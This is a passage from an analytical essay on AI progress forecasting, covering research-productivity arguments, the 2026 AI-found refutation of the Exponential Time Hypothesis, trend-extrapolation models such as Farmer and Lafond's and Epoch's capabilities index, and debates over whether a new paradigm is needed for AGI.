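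Progress can speed up even while research productivity falls, if research effort grows fast enough. If productivity falls 7 percent a year while effort grows 20 percent, the rate of progress rises by about 12 percent in the first year, because 0.93 × 1.20 is 1.116. Faster progress would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so research productivity would start to fall more steeply, by an amount that depends on the field. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that doubling the density of chips raised the effort needed for the next doubling by only about 15 percent, and that doubling the productivity of the whole economy would raise the effort needed to double it again more than eightfold.

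The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks constant. Bloom and colleagues treat a steady percentage gain as constant progress, but in absolute terms, a chip researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per year as one in 1971.

The pace of AI progress depends on how fast research effort can grow. Human researchers take decades to raise and train. If AI systems can do research, effort can grow as fast as companies can build chips and improve the models. This is why forecasters who expect machines to speed up their own improvement accept Bloom and colleagues' data but do not conclude that progress will slow.

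### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad used these data in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue against the claim that an intelligence explosion will make AI systems many times more intelligent than people. He thinks that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

David Chalmers, one of these defenders, assumed that a system 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor could design a successor that was another 10 percent better. Thorstad replies that good ideas become harder to find, so the next gain might be 9 percent and the one after that smaller still. He adds that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed, and that energy shortages and the size of atoms will constrain hardware. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind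 it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computation for steady gains in rating.

The point about bottlenecks is sound, but it still allows for a large acceleration. If AI did nine tenths of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast. That would be far short of a singularity but still the largest acceleration in the history of science.

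The chess example also depends on the scale. Suppose doubling a program's computation adds 60 points to its rating. Under the standard rating formula, 60 points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.4. If computation grows exponentially, the rating then rises linearly while the odds grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues leave open which scale suits AI in general. Progress will be slow if each step in ability takes exponentially more effective compute, but exponential if ability rises in proportion to compute.

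"Can Accelerating Technological Progress Be Ruled Out?" cites Thorstad for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is a strong assumption. The paper also predicts that frictions will bend any real growth curve into an S-shape well before it becomes infinite, though it says nobody knows when. This is consistent with its conclusion that an acceleration cannot be ruled out. Thorstad gives good reasons to think runaway growth over many orders of magnitude is improbable, but most don't apply to a rate of progress that doubles once.

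### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Intractability arguments rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and one of the most widely used assumptions in computer science recently turned out to be false.

It concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each problem is a list of conditions with up to three alternatives each, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the *n* variables meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps. Over the years, researchers reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ. For 100 variables, that cuts the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to under 10¹².

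In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant *c* greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in 2ᶜⁿ steps. If it is true, researchers might get from 1.31ⁿ to 1.2ⁿ or 1.1ⁿ, but they could never get the base below some number greater than 1.

Theorists then built on it by showing that a fast algorithm for a new problem would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and concluding that the new problem must be hard. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of such results at "hundreds if not thousands". Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

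An internal OpenAI model found a refutation on October 16, 2026. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. OpenAI published the refutation on October 26, and hours later Anthropic posted its own, which one of its models had also found on October 16. In both algorithms the exponent is at most a constant times *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*). As *n* grows, this bound eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*.

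Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had published probabilities for many open questions in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019). He gave ETH a 70 percent chance of being true, but gave only 25 percent to a stronger version, SETH, under which no algorithm is much faster than 2ⁿ once the conditions can have any fixed number of alternatives. His doubts were mostly about SETH, although The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* calls him a longtime skeptic of ETH. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Williams says he is "on the record as not believing this hypothesis".

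A leading expert saw a 30 percent chance that an assumption behind hundreds of papers was false. The papers were still correct, because they proved only that certain problems were hard if ETH was true. It was readers who forgot this condition who ruled out fast algorithms for those problems.

SETH was disproved along with ETH. Majdoddin (2026) points out in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, a related conjecture about meeting as many conditions as possible, is also false. Subexponential algorithms now exist for other classic problems, such as finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies several variants with no known subexponential algorithm, most of which require the chosen points to form a connected whole.

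An algorithm that theorists had ruled out by assuming ETH appeared within weeks of ETH's refutation. It solves Cluster Editing, the problem of deciding whether adding or deleting at most *k* links can split a network into separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. Researchers had conjectured that the difficult part of the running time could grow more slowly than exponentially in *k*, but others soon showed that this was impossible if ETH was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gave an algorithm with this running time.

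Most of the other results still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with an older conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out algorithms whose exponent grows like *n* to any fixed power below 1, such as *n*⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms are consistent with it because their exponent grows faster than any such power.

The refutation has had no practical effect on solving 3-SAT either. Majdoddin estimated how many variables a problem must have before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. Even after his improvements, the number for general 3-SAT was about 2^(8.6 billion), while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

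### What the arguments exclude

P versus NP remains open. The new algorithms are much faster than exponential ones for large enough problems, but they are still far from polynomial. ETH implied that P and NP are different, but they can be different even if ETH is false.

This matters because van Rooij and colleagues never assumed ETH. Their proof relies on the assumption that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. Guerzhoy finds that intractability arguments about language models generally rely on this assumption or on P ≠ NP. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) shows that if a similar assumption is true, there is *some* class of patterns that no fast method can learn. Again, it does not follow that human behaviour belongs to that class.

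The fall of ETH does weaken one step in van Rooij and colleagues' reasoning, their claim that scaling up to human-level situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness alone implies only that the computing time grows faster than every fixed power of *n*, and ETH was the usual way to show that it grows exponentially. P ≠ NP is also in some doubt. Williams put its probability at 80 percent in 2019, so a flawless proof that assumed it could not by itself have made him more than 80 percent sure of the conclusion.

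Only the arguments from physics show that something is impossible for every kind of AI. Computing power cannot grow forever on a limited supply of matter and energy, but this limit does not determine how quickly engineers approach it. Van Rooij and colleagues show that, if their assumption about NP is true, nobody can build a fast learner that works on every pattern. However, such a learner isn't needed.

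Bloom and colleagues' data make an acceleration less likely wherever research effort stays flat or grows slowly, and Thorstad's objections make a runaway explosion less likely still. Neither rules out the pace of progress doubling by the end of 2028. Showing that a doubling is too unlikely to matter would require forecasting how fast investment and research effort will grow and how fast algorithms will improve.

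## The case that breakthroughs average out into trends

Forecasters who extrapolate trends project the rate of progress that investment, research effort and algorithms have produced together, rather than predicting each one separately. They argue that although nobody can foresee a particular invention, a technology improves through so many inventions that their combined effect is fairly regular. On this view, the trend already includes the effect of past breakthroughs, so adding extra speed for the next one counts it twice.

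### How unpredictable inventions add up

Suppose that inventions arrive independently and at random, 100 a year on average, and that each cuts the cost of a product by the same tiny amount. In about two years out of three, there will be between 90 and 110 inventions, so the cost falls at nearly the same rate every year. Now suppose that inventions average only one a year, but each has 100 times the effect on cost. The long-run rate is the same, but 37 percent of years bring no invention and 26 percent bring two or more.

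Inventions average out into a steady trend when they are numerous, no single one matters more than the rest combined, and they keep arriving at the same rate. If a discovery made later inventions come twice as fast, the trend would be just as smooth but twice as steep.

Moore's law is the standard example. Gordon Moore noticed the pattern in 1965, and engineers kept it going for decades by replacing one technique with another, though they often misjudged when the next one would be ready. Chipmakers had hoped to use extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with light of very short wavelength, in the 2000s, but it did not reach mass production until about 2019. In the meantime they printed the finest layers in several passes with light of longer wavelength, and chips kept getting denser.

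Some of this regularity was deliberate. Chip companies planned around a shared roadmap and kept to it by putting in the growing research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubled, a pattern known as Wright's law. If the percentage is 20, a unit that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost instead falls by a constant percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced.

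Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and technologies and found that the two laws usually forecast about equally well. The reason is simple. Suppose that total production grows at a steady exponential rate. Then

μ = ω × *r*

where *r* is the yearly growth in the logarithm of total production, ω is the change in the logarithm of cost for each unit of that growth, and μ is the resulting yearly change in the logarithm of cost. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year. Someone who looked only at the dates would call this Moore's law.

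The difference matters when production changes pace. If experience causes costs to fall, a company can speed up progress by producing more, without any breakthrough. But the data don't establish that it does, because a fall in price can also raise sales. Lafond and colleagues also cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially. AI forecasters face the same difficulty. Developers' spending and AI performance have risen together for years, so their past growth alone does not show what would happen to performance if spending levelled off.

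### A trend with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a model that lets a forecaster calculate the likely size of the error in advance. Each year,

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. The shocks are permanent, average zero, and have a standard deviation of *s*. After an unusually good year, the forecaster starts from the new, lower cost but still expects it to fall at the old rate. A breakthrough in this model can therefore cause a jump but not an acceleration.

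The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *t* years ahead. The variance of the error is

*s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The first part comes from future shocks, whose variances add up to *s*²*t*. The second comes from error in the drift estimate, which has a variance of *s*²/*m* when it is based on *m* changes. Projecting the estimate over *t* years multiplies that variance by *t*².

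If shocks are roughly 10 percent a year (*s* = 0.1) and ten years of data are used to forecast ten years ahead, the forecast error has a variance of 0.01 × (10 + 10), or 0.2, and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Because the error is measured in logarithms, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. If the forecast is $40, the actual cost should fall between about $26 and $63 roughly two times out of three. This assumes that the forecaster knows *s*; estimating it from the same ten years multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or 9/7, and raises the factor to about 1.7.

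The table applies the simple formula, with ten years of data, to the drifts and shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured.

| | Drift (μ) | Shocks (*s*) | Expected fall in cost over ten years | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2-fold | Factor of 1.1 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | Factor of 2.0 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | About 150-fold | Factor of 2.9 |
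| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | About 4,400-fold | Factor of 41 |

Technologies that improve quickly are also less predictable, which suggests wide margins of error for AI. In DNA sequencing, much of the uncertainty about costs comes from one change of method. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a genome cost about $7 million in October 2007 and about $340,000 a year later, after its centres adopted machines that read many fragments in parallel. A forecast based on the previous six years would have been far too high.

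To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each point in the past data, up to 20 years ahead, using the drift estimated from the previous five yearly changes. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to persistence in the shocks, since a good year tends to follow another good year. They chose a single value for this persistence to match the errors, and the corrected model then fitted well at nearly every horizon. Doubling the variance in the worked example raises the factor from 1.6 to about 1.9.

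The test also gives indirect evidence about acceleration. If rates of progress often changed permanently, errors would grow faster with the horizon than the formula allows, and older data would make forecasts worse. Farmer and Lafond found neither effect, and their forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the 16 years they could test properly. They also found little sign of rare shocks far larger than the rest. Their data include several clear breaks in trend, but these were too small or too uncommon to spoil the forecasts overall. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast.

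This is good evidence that a technology's rate of progress usually persists for a decade or two, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They classed 39 of the remaining 53 as chemicals. They also cite studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computing over longer periods, which means its rate of progress has risen before. Moore's law may therefore be a good approximation only for spans of about 50 years or less.

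### Kurzweil, Modis and the ceiling

Since Kurzweil and Modis both accept that individual technologies level off, their quarrel is about what happens when one technology replaces another.

The usual formula for an S-curve is

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the time at which the curve is halfway up. Well below the ceiling, this is almost the same as an exponential. When *y* has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11 percent higher. At the halfway point it is twice as high. With shocks of 10 percent a year, a forecaster could hardly notice the bend until the technology had used up much more than a tenth of its potential.

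Kurzweil, as quoted by Fisher and Severini, calls the succession of ever steeper curves "a cascade of S-curves". In computing, the cascade runs from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. If every successor has ten times the ceiling of the last and takes ten years to reach it, the sequence grows tenfold per decade as long as successors keep coming. But if the successive ceilings are 10, 15 and 18, the sequence levels off too. Kurzweil's law therefore depends on a steady supply of large breakthroughs.

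In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted an S-curve to a list of milestones in the history of the universe, life and civilization. He placed the present near the curve's midpoint, when change is fastest, so he expects later milestones to come further apart.

Modis's record shows how hard it is to find a ceiling from early data. In *The End of the Internet Rush* (2005), he used S-curves to argue that rapid growth in internet users was ending. About a billion people were online then, and about six billion were by 2025. Smartphones and cheap mobile connections brought in people who had never owned a computer, much as Kurzweil would have expected. Still, the number of users cannot exceed the world's population, so growth will eventually level off. Modis was right about the shape of the curve but put its ceiling far too low, and the ceiling mattered more to anyone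 planning a business or a network in 2005.

### Weaker versions usually come first

Trends may also be smooth because inventors rarely go straight from nothing to a finished product. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to AGI. He argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first, because it is easier to work out how to make. That system would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as AGI itself, so the transformation should be well under way before AGI arrives.

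Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He called this a "slow takeoff", but doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in recent decades. He argued, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", that a slow takeoff would bring large effects sooner, a claim he and Yudkowsky later debated. His argument is a reason to doubt a sudden jump, but anyone who accepts it should still expect an enormous acceleration.

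The second step is weaker than the first. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. A slightly worse reactor can therefore be useless as a source of power. Yudkowsky likewise expects the weaker AI systems that come before the decisive ones to have much less effect on the economy.

But the first step held even in that case. Before Fermi's team started the Chicago reactor in 1942, they had built about 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite and measured how the neutrons multiplied, so they knew roughly how large a working reactor had to be. The public had no warning, because the work was secret and the small piles did nothing outsiders would notice. If AI has a similar threshold, its developers may see it coming from weaker versions that don't affect economic statistics. Even the first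 step is only a tendency, because past technologies have sometimes jumped many years ahead of their trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For AI, forecasters can most easily extrapolate the general index mentioned earlier, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combined nearly 40 tests at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

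The index shows the combined effect of more computation and better methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which sets out the underlying approach, estimates that better software lets developers reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. Epoch AI calls a simple projection of the overall trend a "naive forecast".

Epoch AI based that forecast on a line rising 14 points a year, fitted to 13 models that had each set a record. The last of them was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. By the end of August no model had beaten it, and the record was nearly three points below the line, which could have looked like the start of a slowdown. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

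The trend line was at 168.0 on November 12, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so a score of 174 is just below the upper bound. If the old trend still held, about one new record-setter in twenty would score this high. The six-point lead equals about five months of progress, while AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial only if it equals at least ten years of progress.

A higher score on the index also does not translate directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

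### Why a break shows only afterwards

A trend line summarizes past results, which are the same whether or not the pace is about to change. In August 2024, nothing in the best models' scores showed that OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models.

At first, a break in the trend is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the rate doubled from 14 points a year to 28, scores would pull away from the old line by 14 points a year and take about five months to reach the upper edge of the interval, which is about six points above the line. A doubling in early June 2026 would have put the record at about 174 in early November, but so would a single unusually good model on the old trend. The flat record over the summer is only weak evidence against a doubling in June, because companies release their best models at irregular intervals.

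More data make a break in a trend easier to find, though its date can remain unclear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used scores from December 2021 to December 2025 to compare one straight line with two that meet at a bend. The two lines fitted better, and the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the 90 percent range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. That range ends before the first reasoning model, even though Epoch AI links the speed-up to such models.

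One likely explanation is that the method forced the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster trend, as Epoch AI's later analysis suggests, forcing the lines to meet will put the bend too early. The search also left out the first and last tenth of the dates, so it could not have found a break in the most recent months.

Makrehchi proposes treating AI as a normal technology for as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. This test is a sensible way to notice that a change has happened, but AI would pass it right up until the change. To estimate the chance of a break in advance, a forecaster has to look beyond the trend, at how often other trends have broken and whether inventions are still arriving at the old rate. The rate of invention is particularly uncertain for AI because AI systems now do some of the inventing.

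## The case that one missing breakthrough decides the matter

Some AI researchers think large language models, the text-trained networks behind most of today's leading AI systems, lack something essential to general intelligence. They think more computation will not supply it, so they expect the present trend to break. On this view, progress towards AGI depends on when somebody finds a new paradigm, meaning a basic approach to building AI within which researchers make many smaller improvements. People who hold this view disagree about what is missing, and some expect a wait of decades while others fear a sudden leap.

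### What might be missing

One candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Before customers use a model, its developer normally freezes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The model can take notes and reread them, but it begins every task with the same weights, whereas a person gets better at a job over a year. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers this a basic flaw. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate people and have no goal of their own, so nothing that happens in the world can show that they chose badly.

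Another candidate is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. Developers train language models on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by the age of thirteen. This gap may be easier to narrow than it looks. Abram Demski, who debates fellow AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), came to think so after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants are limited to about as much text as a child hears. Entrants adjusted the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and trained on the same text many times. Their models matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, though GPT-2 could do far less than a thirteen-year-old can.

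The third candidate is the ability to reach ideas outside the pattern of the training data. The philosopher Toby Ord (2024) defined this precisely in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. Suppose someone knows a function's value at certain points and wants to estimate it at a new one.

- In interpolation, the new point is a weighted average of the known points, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
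- In extrapolation, the weights still add up to 1, but some have to be negative or greater than 1.
- In hyperpolation, no weights that add up to 1 will reach the new point.

If all the known points lie on the line *y* = 1, estimating the value at any other point on that line takes interpolation or extrapolation, while estimating it at a point off the line, such as (0, 3), takes hyperpolation. Suppose the values along the line follow √(*x*² + 1). The easiest guess is that *y* makes no difference, which gives a value of 1 at (0, 3). But the 1 in the formula could be *y*², which equals 1 everywhere on the line. The full function would then be √(*x*² + *y*²), which is a cone, and the value at (0, 3) would be 3. Both guesses fit the known points. Ord prefers the cone because its formula has no arbitrary constant, which makes it simpler than √(*x*² + 1). He suggests that current AI lacks fundamental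 creativity largely because it is poor at hyperpolation.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations that also implied radio waves exist. According to the essay, a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted such measurements perfectly without ever finding radio.

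Hyperpolation is a flawed test because its result depends on the choice of coordinates. Four points that do not lie in one plane can reach all of three-dimensional space, and in general *n* + 1 points can reach all of *n*-dimensional space. A training set of trillions of words could easily cover every direction in a model's internal representation. Whether an idea counts as outside the data then depends on how people describe it, and they usually find the right description only after the discovery.

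### One ingredient or many

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. He wanted it to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

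Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), presents OpenAI's chief executive as unexpectedly agreeing with him. Altman had said he would bet that researchers can still find an architecture as far ahead of the transformer as the transformer was of its predecessor. That doesn't concede that major breakthroughs are needed, because someone can expect a better architecture without believing that AGI requires one.

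Benson-Tilsen doubts that a single discovery would be enough. He thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them. Demski replies that AI developers can fix one shortcoming after another because they can try again whenever they fail. He also points out that OpenAI changed its methods substantially twice in two years, with the training that produced ChatGPT in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024.

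A forecast depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. If one discovery is missing and the average wait is ten years, AGI could easily be possible in three years. If five are missing, and researchers have to find them one after another at an average of ten years each, the average total wait is fifty years and an early arrival is very unlikely.

### The same premise, opposite forecasts

The time until AGI on this view is

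*T* = *D* + *M*

where *D* is the time until somebody discovers the new paradigm and *M* is the time it takes to mature.

In October 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1 percent. The contributor argued that language models cannot reach AGI and that nobody knows how long *D* will be. Even if the discovery came soon, they thought *M* was extremely unlikely to be seven years or less. When challenged, they described this as an intuition from watching the field, and added that researchers with unusual ideas struggle to find funding. Earlier statements by LeCun and Sutton give the contributor's view some support. LeCun said in 2024 that his own research plan would take at least a decade to reach human-level AI, and Sutton had given a 25 percent chance of understanding intelligence by 2030.

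The challenge came from Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe. Byrnes also thinks language models will never become AGI, but he asked how a forecast made in 2018 would have fared. At that time, a handful of papers covered language models, and seven years later the models were solving math olympiad problems.

The two were partly measuring different periods. Byrnes agreed that a line of research takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He was counting from the *last* obscure paper, after which everybody can see that the approach works. The first paper on the next paradigm could have come out ten years ago.

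### Byrnes's sudden paradigm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, sets out how this could happen:

1. People can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without help from any other species. Language models will never do this without people, however much developers improve them.
2. The human brain shows that some algorithm can. Its cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the whole design fits into a small genome. So there is probably a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.
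3. An AI based on it would need very little computation, perhaps a thousandth of what language models took to train in 2022.
4. Once such an AI did anything impressive, it would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent.
5. So at most two years, and possibly only days, would separate an obscure research topic from superintelligence.

The third step can be put into numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform that many in 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to afford this, so he has little faith in rules aimed at giant data centres.

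The fourth step is the unusual one, and Byrnes bases it on the difference between imitation and discovery. A language model gains a lot of ability early because it copies what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the effort would go into making it useful at all, and few obstacles would remain after that. This scenario does not require AI to improve itself, although Byrnes thinks it might near the end.

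Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away. That is longer than many AI researchers expect, but he expects it to arrive with almost no warning.

### Objections to the sudden paradigm

If such a powerful method exists, it is odd that an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars has not found it. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely go undiscovered for long, but points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 somebody proved it with the help of AI. The proof fits his point that a solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it, but is hard to reconcile with his prediction that language models would help to find the next paradigm only in the way ordinary software tools do.

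Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on Byrnes's essay. Like Christiano, he expects a worse version of the breakthrough to come first. He thinks somebody with a huge data centre should be able to get useful work out of a much less efficient version of it long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would let it improve existing products gradually.

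Greenblatt doubts that a simple core implies quick progress. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the essentials of a modern language model, but developers took years to get from the first such models to those of 2025. The comparison with AlphaZero is also weaker than it looks. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, and earlier programs for chess and Go took years to pass through the human range.

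He gives about a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. But although he criticizes Byrnes's scenario, he gives roughly a 10 percent chance to a milder version, in which a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress comes before AI can fully automate AI research. He thinks people who work on AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

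Language models are evidence against a maturation time of two years. They were clearly relevant to AGI by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and four years later they are not superintelligent. Byrnes would reply that they have matured slowly because they learn by imitation. He may be right, but his estimate then depends on a theory of the brain that nobody has yet turned into a working system.

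### Alexander's reply

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the missing ingredient matters less than either side thinks. He draws a family tree of methods, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning in 2024, and asks how far back researchers would have to go. Since the brain is itself a neural network, he expects AGI to branch off somewhere after neural networks. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the language model.

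Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form,

probability that the wait exceeds *t* years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important invention is nine more years. The chance that it comes within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25 percent. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the median wait for something as important is sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within about five. Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm have no reason to call it remote.

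The same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the wait for another breakthrough as important as the transformer exceeds 27 years, and the same chance that the wait for one as important as deep learning exceeds 48. Alexander treats his figures as an upper bound because the number of researchers is growing quickly. But the formula estimates when researchers will find any breakthrough of that importance, which may not be the one AGI requires.

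He expects a new paradigm to mature quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT working up to larger models, and the data centres for this now exist.

In his most original argument, Alexander says that leading laboratories have little reason to gamble on other approaches while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stopped improving, he argues, the laboratories would spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already had, and then progress would resume from the same point at the same speed. If he is right, a breakthrough would keep the trend going rather than speed it up.

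The history of reasoning models partly supports him. *A Bear Case*, an early-2025 forecast, reports that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, fell short of OpenAI's expectations. By then OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. But reasoning models are still transformers trained on text, so this was a shallow change compared with the one LeCun or Byrnes has in mind. The claim that laboratories could make a deeper change within months assumes that the right idea is already available, which Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen would deny.

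### How long a paradigm takes to mature

Both sides appeal to history, and they get very different answers from it.

| Method | Starting point | Success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest, 2012 | 42 |
| LSTM, the transformer's main predecessor for text | First full paper, 1997 | Google Translate adopts it, 2016 | 19 |
| Transformer | First paper, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
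| Step-by-step reasoning | Paper on "chain of thought", 2022 | First reasoning model, 2024 | 2 |

The intervals get shorter down the table, but this is only weak evidence that paradigms now mature faster. The choice of starting points is partly subjective. The mathematics of backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight in a network, dates from 1970, but most researchers learned of its use in neural networks from a 1986 paper. Counting from 1986 shortens the interval from 42 years to 26. The last two entries are also refinements of the first, so they built on decades of earlier work.

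The table leaves out every method that has not succeeded. In 2017, the year of the transformer, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a new kind of image-recognition network built from "capsules". It attracted a lot of attention but never displaced the existing methods. A forecaster who counts only successful methods will underestimate how long a typical idea takes. Including the others is difficult because the forecaster doesn't know how long they will take, or whether they will succeed at all.

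Deep learning had to wait for fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled images. Far more computing power and many more trained engineers are available now than in 2012, which is a good reason to expect a shorter wait for a new paradigm. How much shorter depends on the method. Data centres and software built for transformers might suit a similar kind of network very well but a brain-like algorithm badly.

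None of the successes in the table was AGI, either. They show how long a method took to beat its rivals, and matching people at everything may take much longer. With so few cases, a maturation time of seven years wouldn't be surprising, but we can't count on it, and the history doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1 percent.

### What language models could never do

Confident claims about the limits of language models have held up poorly in 2026. *A Bear Case* predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring small conveniences and meaningless gains on tests, but nothing paradigm-shifting. In October 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum said that mathematicians were using the models as search engines, and that a model that could read the literature and produce new proofs on request would count as having a novel idea. Six months later, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math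 Has Arrived* (2026) described systems that had stated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with minimal human help.

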